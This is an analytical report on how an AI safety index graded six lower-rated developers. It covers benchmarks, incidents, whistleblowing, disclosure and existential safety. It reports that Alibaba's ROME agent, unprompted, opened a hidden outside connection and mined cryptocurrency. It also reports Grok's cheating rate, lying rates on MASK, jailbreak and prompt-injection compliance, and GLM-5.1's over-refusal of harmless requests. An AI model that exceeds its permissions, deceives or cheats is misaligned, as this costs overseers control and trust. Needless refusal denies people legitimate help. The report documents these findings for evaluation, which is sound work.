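The benchmarks also covered newer Chinese models (GLM-5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max) than the institute's risk assessment did (GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max). For xAI, the benchmarks covered Grok 4.3 and the risk assessment covered Grok 4.1. A company's grades in the two domains may therefore be based on models that behave differently.

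### How solid the scores are

HELM Safety averages depend heavily on BBQ, which gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would get about a third right, but Mistral Large 3 scored 0.14 and Gemini scored 0, which suggests that some models lost points for answering in the wrong format. Gemini's published average of 0.87 appears to leave out BBQ, since including the zero would lower it to 0.70.

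Leaving BBQ out for every model would change the order of the lower group. GLM-5.1, which had a perfect BBQ score, would fall from 0.81 to 0.77 and drop below Mistral Large 3. Grok 4.3 would rise from 0.87 to about 0.94. Qwen would stay on top at 0.99, so Alibaba Cloud's result depends much less on BBQ than Z.ai's does.

GLM-5.1's AIR-Bench result may also reflect excessive refusal, because AIR-Bench doesn't penalize models for refusing harmless requests. On XSTest, which does, GLM-5.1 scored 0.46, while every other model scored at least 0.75. But excessive refusal can't fully explain GLM-5.1's results, because it had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests that an overcautious model should refuse easily.

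The Center for AI Safety's tests separate the companies more clearly. In the next table, lower figures are better.

| Test | What it measures | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral | Leading three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Success of attacks on AI agents | 90.1 | 75.8 | No score | 90.9 | 90.9 | 41.5 to 68.0 |
| Virology refusal | Hazardous virology questions not refused | 43.9 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 42.3 to 99.5 |
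| Humanity's Last Exam | Gap between confidence and accuracy | 42.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 57.1 | 80.5 | 28.1 to 50.3 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 48.3 | 15.8 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 58.6 | 9.9 to 53.8 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 53.7 | 56.6 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 66.1 | 52.0 to 56.0 |
| TextQuests | Needless harm in adventure games | 3.9 | 22.0 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 19.5 | 18.8 to 24.4 |

The institute describes the virology figure as a refusal rate but counts a high figure as bad, so it must be the share of questions that the model did not refuse. On that reading, Grok 4.3 refused more than half of the hazardous questions, while the Chinese models, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini refused almost none, so this failing isn't limited to Chinese models. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons would rank xAI above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on this evidence, which is the opposite of their order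 in the domain grades.

By contrast, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 was more honest than xAI's Grok 4.3 on the MASK benchmark. GLM-5.1 lied in about 16% of cases, slightly less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 lied in 48%, barely less often than Grok 4.1.

Alibaba Cloud's average in this collection looks better than it should because Qwen has no score for Agent Red Teaming, on which the rest of the lower group did badly. On the five tests Qwen took, it averaged 56.3, worse than DeepSeek's 54.1 and Z.ai's 50.3. To beat DeepSeek over all six, Qwen would need to score below about 80 on Agent Red Teaming. GLM-5.1 scored below that, but the other three models in the lower group scored around 90.

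### Outside tests of Chinese models

In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

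DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious prompts in a jailbreaking test, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI is not a neutral party. In an announcement from NIST, its parent agency, the Commerce Secretary called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Its lack of neutrality is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, but not in itself a reason to think the numbers are wrong. The Center for AI Safety's tests also found DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro much easier to attack than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

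The choice of American models matters more for the comparison between countries. CAISI used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the best safety grades in the index, and did not include Meta or xAI. On Agent Red Teaming, which tests a similar weakness, Grok 4.3 did almost exactly as badly as V4 Pro. CAISI's figures are good evidence that DeepSeek was far behind the leading companies in 2025, but they can't show that Chinese models are worse than those of American companies with lower safety grades.

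The jailbreak results for DeepSeek's models are also getting old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, but its headline result was that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). That result doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weakness to jailbreaks.

CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are more favorable. The model appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but it would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In the index, GLM-5.1 similarly scored better than DeepSeek at resisting attacks but refused almost no virology requests.

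The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* was harsher on GLM-5.2, describing open models as far behind on safety. This could still be consistent with Z.ai's C-, because many of the index's benchmarks use direct requests for harmful content, and a model that refuses those may still fail against a skilled attacker.

Gray Swan's test of how often models cheat on tasks also casts some doubt on Z.ai's lead over xAI. According to iAfrica, Z.ai's models were among the worst, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time. An OpenAI model had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

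### Watermarks and privacy

Chinese law probably raised the Chinese companies' grades for watermarking. Since 2025 a national standard has required AI companies to label the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and the institute gives all three Chinese companies a "Yes" on that basis. It found no watermarking at xAI or Mistral. Meta labels realistic images made with its assistant, but the institute found no sign that it marks text.

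A legal duty to label content doesn't prove that a company's labels work, and the institute doesn't report testing them. It does note that the government has acted against companies that failed to comply, which makes it more reasonable to assume the labels work. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, watermarking could account for at most 0.48 points of a domain grade, about half the distance between a D- and a C-. Watermarking could have helped Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud pass Meta, but it couldn't have put them ahead by itself.

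The companies differ little on privacy. All six in the lower group train on users' input by default, although Mistral exempts customers of its enterprise service and paid API. xAI and Meta also use posts from their social networks, and Alibaba gives users no way to opt out.

### What the incidents establish

Reviewers said more about incidents than about watermarks or privacy when they explained the American companies' low grades. The institute's sheet lists incidents ranging from a jury's finding to claims untested in court.

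| Company | Incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok made sexualized images of real people, including minors | Counts by journalists and researchers; a class action makes further allegations |
| Meta | Misled consumers about safety and endangered children | Jury finding, with a $375 million penalty |
| Meta | Let minors use chatbots for romantic and sexual talk | Allegation in court filings, which Meta disputes |
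| Alibaba Cloud | An agent opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | Disclosed by Alibaba's own researchers |
| DeepSeek | Left a database open to anyone on the internet | Discovered by the security company Wiz |
| Z.ai | An app collected more data than users had authorized | Stated by a Chinese government center |
| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 code repositories | Breach confirmed by Mistral |

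Bloomberg reported that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. Both figures are outside estimates, but they imply similar hourly rates.

xAI first blamed its users, warning on 4 January 2026 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Eleven days later, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Guardian then reported that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. In March three teenagers sued, alleging that Grok had used their photos to produce child sexual abuse material. The lawsuit's claims about them are still allegations, but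 xAI's own fix confirms that Grok had been able to edit real people's photos this way.

One of Meta's two entries concerns its platforms in general rather than its AI models. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The verdict is the firmest finding against any company in the lower group. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million total implies 75,000 violations.

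In filings unsealed in January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite warnings from his staff. Meta said the state had picked documents selectively, and before the trial it asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The institute doesn't report how the judge ruled, so the verdict can't be taken to confirm the chatbot claim. One reviewer nevertheless cited the $375 million in explaining Meta's grade. It seems to be fair evidence of how Meta treats children but weak evidence of harm from AI.

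During training, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME, with 30 billion parameters, began to probe internal networks without being instructed to. It opened a hidden connection from Alibaba Cloud to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this before the research team did, and the researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers credited Alibaba for having "properly addressed it".

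An agent that escapes its instructions in this way is a more direct sign of future danger than most of the other entries, but it did no known harm to the public. A domain about current harms should arguably give it little weight, as the reviewers seem to have done. The indicator also depends on disclosure. Alibaba is on the list because it published its findings, and a company that kept a similar event quiet would not be listed for it.

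Alibaba may have received credit it didn't earn. Its entry includes detailed survey answers about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, but Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey. The answers presumably belong to another company, perhaps Z.ai, whose incident preparations the reviewers praised. There is no way to tell whether any reviewer noticed the discrepancy.

The remaining incidents are less serious than xAI's, but not trivial. DeepSeek left a database open, exposing more than a million records, including users' conversations. It secured the database within about half an hour of Wiz's warning but never replied to Wiz. Mistral was mainly the victim of a theft, which it said had not affected its core systems or user data.

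### Military use

Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, so the indicator probably had little effect on how the lower-rated companies ranked. The evidence would make those companies difficult to compare on military use anyway.

The Western companies announce their military work. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies in November 2024 and is developing battlefield headsets with the arms company Anduril. xAI has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Mistral earns 10% to 15% of its revenue from defense, and its chief executive has said that decisions about how customers use its models "are not our business".

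Most of the institute's entries for the Chinese companies are American accusations. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, saying it had advanced China's military modernization. Z.ai says this has no factual basis. In a memo, the White House accused Alibaba of helping military operations against American targets. Alibaba called this "completely false", and the Financial Times could not verify it, though Alibaba did found a company with the state-owned arms maker Norinco in 2015.

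Norinco has also shown a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, Norinco could have built the vehicle without DeepSeek's help. An American official claimed that DeepSeek had given the Chinese military more than its open models, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions.

In its summary, the institute says xAI is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but in its grading sheet it attributes those words to Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. The criticism may still be fair, because xAI has emphasized what its models can do for soldiers rather than any limits on their use.

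### More users, courts and reporters

Western companies may have worse records partly because more people can see what goes wrong. Grok posted its images on a public social network, where journalists could count them. American courts made Meta's internal documents public. If a Chinese chatbot made similar images in private conversations, outsiders might never find out. The indicator doesn't adjust for the number of users or press attention.

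Government testers have also paid less attention to Chinese models. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had published only on American systems until 2026. The first Chinese model to get its own assessment was Kimi K3, from Moonshot, which isn't in the index. The official also recalled that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results languished inside the government. The official was arguing for tougher treatment of Chinese AI, but this account supports the idea that failures in Chinese models are easier to miss.

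This objection applies most strongly to Meta. Its grade is based on incidents and policies, with no benchmark results to weigh against them, and its worst incident arose from its social media business, which Z.ai has no equivalent of. If Z.ai had faced the same lawsuits and document requests, its record might look worse. The grades therefore don't show that GLM does less harm than Muse Spark.

Greater public attention explains much less in xAI's case. It may explain why people learned about Grok's images so quickly, but not why Grok generated them or why the app still did so after xAI announced a fix. OpenAI has a longer list of incidents than xAI, including lawsuits over deaths and two mass shootings whose suspects had used ChatGPT. It still received a C, so a long list of incidents doesn't necessarily lead to a poor rating if reviewers think well enough of a company's safeguards.

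Mistral also counts against the objection. It operates under European courts and a free press, but it failed because of weak benchmark results rather than bad publicity, and the institute lists no harm to the public from its models.

### Tests in English

The four benchmark collections are mostly in English, but many people who use Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek write in Chinese. A model could refuse a dangerous request in one language and answer it in the other. High scores for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may therefore be weak evidence of how well their models protect users in China.

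There is some evidence that Chinese models behave differently in different languages. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This finding concerns political censorship rather than help with weapons or abuse, and the index does not cover Moonshot. It shows that developers can train a model to refuse more in one language than another. If models refused harmful requests in the same pattern, English tests would make Chinese models look less safe than they are.

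The objection applies to Western models too. xAI's earlier model cards covered refusals only in English, and the index doesn't test how Grok responds to dangerous requests in Chinese. Testing all the models on the same harmful requests in both languages would settle the question. Until someone does that, English-only testing makes the Chinese companies' C- less certain but doesn't justify lowering it. It doesn't affect their lead over Meta, which has no benchmark scores in any language.

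## Governance and disclosure

In July 2026 Meta received the lower group's highest grades in governance and information sharing, a D+ in each. In governance, Alibaba Cloud got a D- and the other four companies failed.

Meta accounts for the whole Western lead in these two domains. If each letter grade counts at its lowest value, Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.43 in governance and 1.0 in information sharing, compared with 0.23 and 0.9 for the Chinese companies. Without Meta, the Western averages drop to 0 and 0.85, below the Chinese averages.

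### Legal structure

One of the four governance indicators covers whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI also have power over how each company is run.

The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese companies simply as for-profit companies, so legal structure can't explain why Meta scored higher than the other four. xAI adopted a stronger structure in April 2023, when it became a benefit corporation in Nevada, but dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation. Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

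### Whistleblower policies

The other three governance indicators cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated whistleblowers. Employees are often the first to notice that a model is behaving dangerously or that managers are ignoring a test result, and outsiders may never find out if those employees are afraid to speak up.

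The institute scored the quality of each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using international standards and some AI-specific additions. It gave a zero wherever it had no information.

| Area | Leading three | Meta | xAI | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral | Z.ai and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 6 to 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
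| Investigations | 3 to 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 6 to 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.4 to 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Meta's policy is close to those of the leading three, although Meta doesn't publish it in full. The institute relied on Meta's public harassment policy and its survey answers. xAI's score also depends on survey answers, which it gave for the previous edition. Alibaba Cloud earned its points with a general code of ethics that bans retaliation. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but publishes neither in detail. Mistral's average looks too high because its item scores total only 4 points, compared with 17 for Alibaba Cloud.

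Meta's policy has important gaps. The company scored zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. It is developing a procedure for reporting violations of its AI safety framework, but the reports would go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. An employee who thought Meta had released a model too early would therefore be reporting to the officer who approved the release.

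National law may explain part of the difference between Meta and the Chinese companies. According to the institute, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, while California requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. But xAI has published no whistleblowing policy either, and Mistral, which operates under EU whistleblower rules, scored barely above zero.

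### Treatment of people who spoke out

Meta's record is worse than its policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, and an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

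The dispute concerns a memoir rather than a warning about an AI model, but it is relevant to AI safety because a similar agreement could equally deter an AI researcher from speaking out. Meta also scored zero on whether a company states that such agreements cannot block reports about safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored at least 7 out of 10. One reviewer said that Meta's enforcement of the agreement and other attempts to suppress dissent had lowered its rating.

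Alibaba's case is older and arguably more serious. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but in November it also fired the employee, saying she had spread false information. It dismissed ten other employees who had publicized the case. The institute advises reviewers to weight evidence from the past two years twice as heavily as older evidence, so this case should have counted for less than Meta's.

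In July 2025, xAI insiders leaked documents about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. The leak suggests some employees were uneasy about how xAI might use the recordings, but the institute reports no retaliation.

xAI failed governance and Alibaba Cloud passed, even though xAI had the higher policy score and no comparable retaliation case. The institute doesn't explain this result. The difference may be small, because the institute rounds averages down. It is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers hold Chinese companies to a tougher standard.

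### No evidence either way

The institute found no public whistleblower policy at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral, and no reports of retaliation, leaks or disputes over non-disclosure agreements at these companies. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted in the companies' favor that nobody had reported an incident.

All three companies still failed. Under the written scale, a company with no credible system of accountability gets an F, and outsiders can hardly find an unpublished system credible. But disagreement among the reviewers may have affected the scores without changing the letter grades.

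A company can easily post a policy on its website, so it is reasonable to mark it down for not doing so. A clean record is much harder to interpret than a missing policy. The company may treat critics well, but its employees may instead be too afraid to speak, or journalists may have little access to them. The institute cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Under those conditions, the lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence of how DeepSeek treats its staff.

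Mistral's record is equally clean, and it is slightly more informative than DeepSeek's because Mistral is based in a country with a free press. But both companies attract much less press scrutiny than Meta, and a company may have few known disputes because it has fewer former employees.

Z.ai supplied no evidence on whistleblowing in the survey. It chose the answer "no changes since last year", which skips the remaining questions on the topic. Google DeepMind chose the same answer, and the institute scored it on details it had provided earlier. Z.ai scored zero, so it had probably provided nothing useful earlier either.

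### What companies tell the public

The information-sharing domain covers a wider range of practices, and the companies' results are less consistent.

| | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| System prompts | Unpublished | Published for several Grok products | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
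| Behavior specification | Promised | None | None | None | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Declined to sign | Signed one chapter | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | Signed |
| Known position on AI laws | Has lobbied against several | Mostly silent | None listed | Helped write a labeling standard | Helped write a security standard | Calls the EU's law workable |

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. xAI publishes some of its system prompts, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not. xAI began publishing them after two unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt in 2025. The first led Grok to censor political content, and the second led it to make racially charged statements. xAI promised to keep the published prompts up to date, but when the institute checked for the July 2026 edition, the latest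 update was from December 2025.

A *behavior specification* describes how a company wants its model to behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a detailed one. Meta has promised to publish one and to report how well its models follow it. The specification should cover topics such as honesty and whether the model accepts being shut down.

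Specifications would be particularly useful for open models. Someone who runs GLM-5 or DeepSeek V4 on their own computer can write a new system prompt, so the developer's prompt is a poor guide to what the model will do. A specification would describe what the developer tried to train into the model, and users could then test whether the training worked.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary set of guidelines for complying with its AI Act. Mistral and the leading three companies signed it in full, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was the only company to refuse, yet it got the best grade in the lower group. Mistral, which also signed the Seoul commitments, got one of the two worst grades. Signing therefore seems to have had little influence on the grades, and not signing probably did little to lower the Chinese companies' grades.

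None of the lower group submitted a report under the G7's Hiroshima process, in which companies answer a long questionnaire about AI safety and the OECD publishes the answers. The institute notes next to each Chinese company that it isn't based in a G7 country. The institute makes no such allowance for Meta, xAI or Mistral, which are based in G7 countries.

Meta did better on incident reporting. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, and it says it will give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI. The institute found no comparable commitments at xAI or Mistral. For the three Chinese companies, it lists only the legal duty to report unlawful content and misuse, in identical words, so the entries don't show reviewers how each company handles incidents in practice.

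### Positions on AI laws

Of the companies in the lower group, Meta has the longest record of opposing AI regulation. It lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and against SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. In 2025 it opposed New York's RAISE Act through industry groups and supported a federal override of state AI laws. One of those groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also opposed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed.

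xAI has taken almost no public positions as a company, although Musk personally supported SB 1047. Reviewers criticized this gap between his statements and the company's conduct.

Alibaba helped write the mandatory national standard on labeling AI-generated content, and DeepSeek helped write a voluntary one on the security of generative AI. The institute lists nothing for Z.ai. A company can use its place on a drafting committee to weaken a standard, so taking part doesn't show that it supports strict rules. Outsiders can read Meta's arguments to lawmakers but can't tell what Alibaba or DeepSeek asked for.

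Meta would probably have done badly if reviewers had judged this item alone. They criticized its "weak disclosure record" and its hostility to safety rules, but noted that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after changing the leadership of its AI work. This, along with its survey answers and incident-reporting commitments, may explain why Meta finished slightly ahead of the others. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

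### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Meta and xAI signed a White House accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

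Reviewers found that neither Meta nor xAI has an independent check on its safety framework, a gap that an external auditor would fill. The accord came almost three months after the July grades, so it could affect only a later edition. All six signatories are American, so if the institute adds the accord to the list of voluntary commitments, it should make the same allowance for Chinese and European companies that it makes for Chinese ones under the G7 process.

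### Openness about training data

DeepSeek is known for openness largely because it publishes research papers and model weights, which this part of the safety index barely covers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), comes closer to measuring that kind of openness. It gives developers one point for each adequate disclosure.

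Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* (December 2025) gave DeepSeek 4 of the first 15 points, which all concern training data. DeepSeek earned them by explaining how it generates synthetic data (training text written by a model), why it needs such data, and how and why it filters its data. It scored zero on naming its public datasets, web crawler and licensed sources, and on describing the pay and location of the people who write training data.

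The scoring is strict enough that a developer can disclose a fair amount about an item and still get no point for it. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained the base version of V3 on web pages and e-books, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM still gave it no point for data acquisition, because DeepSeek hadn't explained how it obtained the e-books or all the additional data for R1.

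DeepSeek's result is consistent with its D- for information sharing, but the two ratings measure different things. A developer could list every dataset it used and still have no plan for handling a dangerous model. These 15 items also do not show whether transparency differs by country, which would require a comparison with Meta and xAI on the same items.

### Does answering the survey raise a grade?

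Ratings for governance and information sharing depend partly on the institute's survey. When the institute published the December 2025 edition, Cumming called five companies' participation "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

| Company | Answered for December 2025 | Answered for July 2026 | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
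| Meta | No | Yes | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | -0.24 |
| xAI | Yes | No | -0.52 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | -0.11 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | No | Not applicable |

Score changes did not consistently match whether companies answered. Meta's score rose when it started answering, and xAI's fell by half a point when it stopped. But DeepSeek, which answered neither time, lost slightly more than xAI, and Z.ai, which answered both times, lost more than Alibaba Cloud, which never answered.

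Too much else changed between the two editions to isolate the effect of the survey. Meta revised its safety framework and published a long report on Muse Spark's risks. xAI was assessed on a new indicator for safety incidents after the scandal over Grok's images. xAI didn't answer the survey in 2026, but the institute still used its earlier answers to score its whistleblower policy.

Recent policy improvements could also lead a company to answer, since it has more to gain from describing them and may expect a better grade. Meta's new testing and its decision to answer could both have come from the change in its AI leadership.

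Survey participation is one of ten indicators in information sharing, so with equal weights it could add at most 0.07 points to the overall score. The answers can matter more because reviewers also use them in other domains. For example, moving from an F to a D+ in governance would add between 0.1 and 0.28 points overall. A company with a good but unpublished whistleblower policy therefore has an incentive to answer.

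Z.ai reported having all five emergency measures on the institute's list, including a 24-hour duty roster. The institute's sheet on safety incidents attributes the same answers to Alibaba Cloud, so Z.ai's disclosure may have helped a competitor.

Z.ai also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai has not published a framework, however, so nobody outside the company knows what level of risk would trigger the notification. Other answers showed weaknesses, such as the lack of outside testing before release.

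The institute could directly measure how survey answers affect grades by asking some reviewers to grade the same companies without seeing the answers. If Meta's and Z.ai's grades fell, the difference would show how much they had gained by answering. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Mistral would also have a better idea of how much not answering lowers their grades.

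## Existential safety

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all six companies in the lower group an F for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. In July 2025 and December 2025, every company in the lower group that was then in the index also failed this domain. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes all nine companies as failing. That matches the tone of the reviewers' comments but not the grades, since a D is a pass.

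The domain covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches human abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) or far exceeds them (superintelligence). People might lose control of such a system, or someone might use it to cause a catastrophe.

### The four indicators

For the first indicator, strategy, reviewers look for a published plan explaining how the company would keep a very capable system aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intend) and how it would detect and contain a misaligned one. The company should also state when it would halt development and how it would stop insiders from using the system to seize political power. The institute also looks for numerical limits on the chance that control fails, but found none at any of the nine companies.

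Internal monitoring and control mainly apply before release, when a company's own staff are usually the first to give a new model long tasks. Reviewers want concrete methods, not just general promises to monitor, for catching a model that is scheming (appearing to cooperate while pursuing other aims).

For technical safety research, the institute counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. Model cards and papers on hallucinations don't qualify. The last indicator, support for outside researchers, covers mentoring, grants and deeper access to models than ordinary customers get.

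On the written grading scale, a D requires only a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, while an F means no credible strategy. The institute found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies, which passed, and says they scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The three had published 114 qualifying papers since 2023, compared with 13 from all the lower-scoring companies combined. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has pledged $7.5 million to a similar fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute.

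A company in the lower group could probably pass without solving the problem of control. Some steps toward a passing grade would be cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, give outside researchers credits for using their models, typically worth up to $1,000. A large research program would cost far more and might still not earn a good grade. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". This criticism applies to Anthropic, one of the two companies with the best grade, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made interpretability a priority.

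### The evidence for the lower group

| Company | Strategy | Internal monitoring and control | Safety papers since 2023 | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No full strategy; framework covers loss of control | Promises reports on the risks of internal use | 9 | Early access for outside testers |
| xAI | None found | None found | 0 | None found |
| Z.ai | Says it has an internal plan | Reports logging and live monitoring | 0 | Open weights |
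| Alibaba Cloud | None found | None found | 4 | Open weights for some models |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | 0 | Open weights and training checkpoints |
| Mistral | None found | None found | 0 | Open weights |

Meta probably came closest to passing. In the April 2026 version of its framework, it added loss of control as a risk, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. It also listed wider concerns, such as models that copy themselves elsewhere, acquire resources on their own or become so integrated that people can no longer oversee them. But it made no binding commitment to assess or reduce these wider risks.

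When the institute's survey asked whether Meta had a plan to keep AGI controllable, Meta said yes and linked to this framework. The institute didn't accept the framework as an existential safety strategy, and Meta had just removed its promise to stop development at the highest level of risk. Still, Meta seems to fit the scale's description of a D, which covers vague or incomplete plans, better than its description of an F. Some reviewers may have given Meta a D, since a published F can include passing grades from individual reviewers.

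xAI had the least to show on these four indicators. It did promise in its August 2025 framework to shut a system down completely until it had developed a more targeted response. That would be useful in an emergency, but it isn't a plan for a system that resists being shut down. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of continuing work on existential risk. xAI did not answer the survey, which asks companies to describe such teams, so it may have one that reviewers didn't know about. If so, the team had published nothing that the institute counted.

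Z.ai's position changed between the last two editions, although its grade did not. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had no explicit strategy but was "actively developing one", which reviewers counted in its favor. By July 2026 Z.ai said it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained about the solutions. Anthropic also chose the survey answer "Yes, internally", but it linked to a published compliance framework and had published 46 safety papers.

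Uncertainty is a weak reason for keeping the whole plan private. Z.ai could publish a provisional version and revise it, as Meta and Google DeepMind do with their frameworks. An outline would at least show whether the plan is a detailed program or a page of principles.

Z.ai told the institute more about internal monitoring than any other company in the lower group. It reported that it logs all staff inputs and model outputs, keeps the records for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity. It also reported live monitoring, with automatic editing or replacement of suspicious outputs. It did not report restricting staff access to versions of its models without safety training, another option in the survey. Its testing requirements are looser for internal use than for public release.

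Z.ai chose these descriptions from a multiple-choice survey, and nobody has verified them. In December, reviewers called the monitoring and control measures Z.ai had disclosed by then relatively concrete but inadequate for "powerful scheming AI". Even so, Z.ai's answers suggest that it has done some work in this area.

Alibaba Cloud has published four qualifying papers, one in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026. This is less than half of Meta's total but more than xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai combined. The counts of zero depend partly on the institute's own search. It started from a list by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch and added entries for these five companies, so it may have missed some Chinese work.

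Alibaba's agent ROME mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to. A firewall caught this, but a system that monitored the agent itself might have caught it sooner. The institute found no public plan for such a system at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

DeepSeek contributes mainly by releasing its model weights and intermediate checkpoints. The index counts releasing weights as support for research, but in December two reviewers questioned whether releasing those of frontier models does more harm than good. DeepSeek may therefore have received little credit for its releases.

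### What identical grades can show

With six Fs, the letter grades in this domain cannot show whether Chinese companies do worse than Western ones. They show only that failure is common to both groups. The Future of Life Institute also published numerical domain scores in December 2025, and these reveal some differences within the F:

| Company | Existential safety score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
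| xAI | 0.40 |
| Meta | 0.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 |

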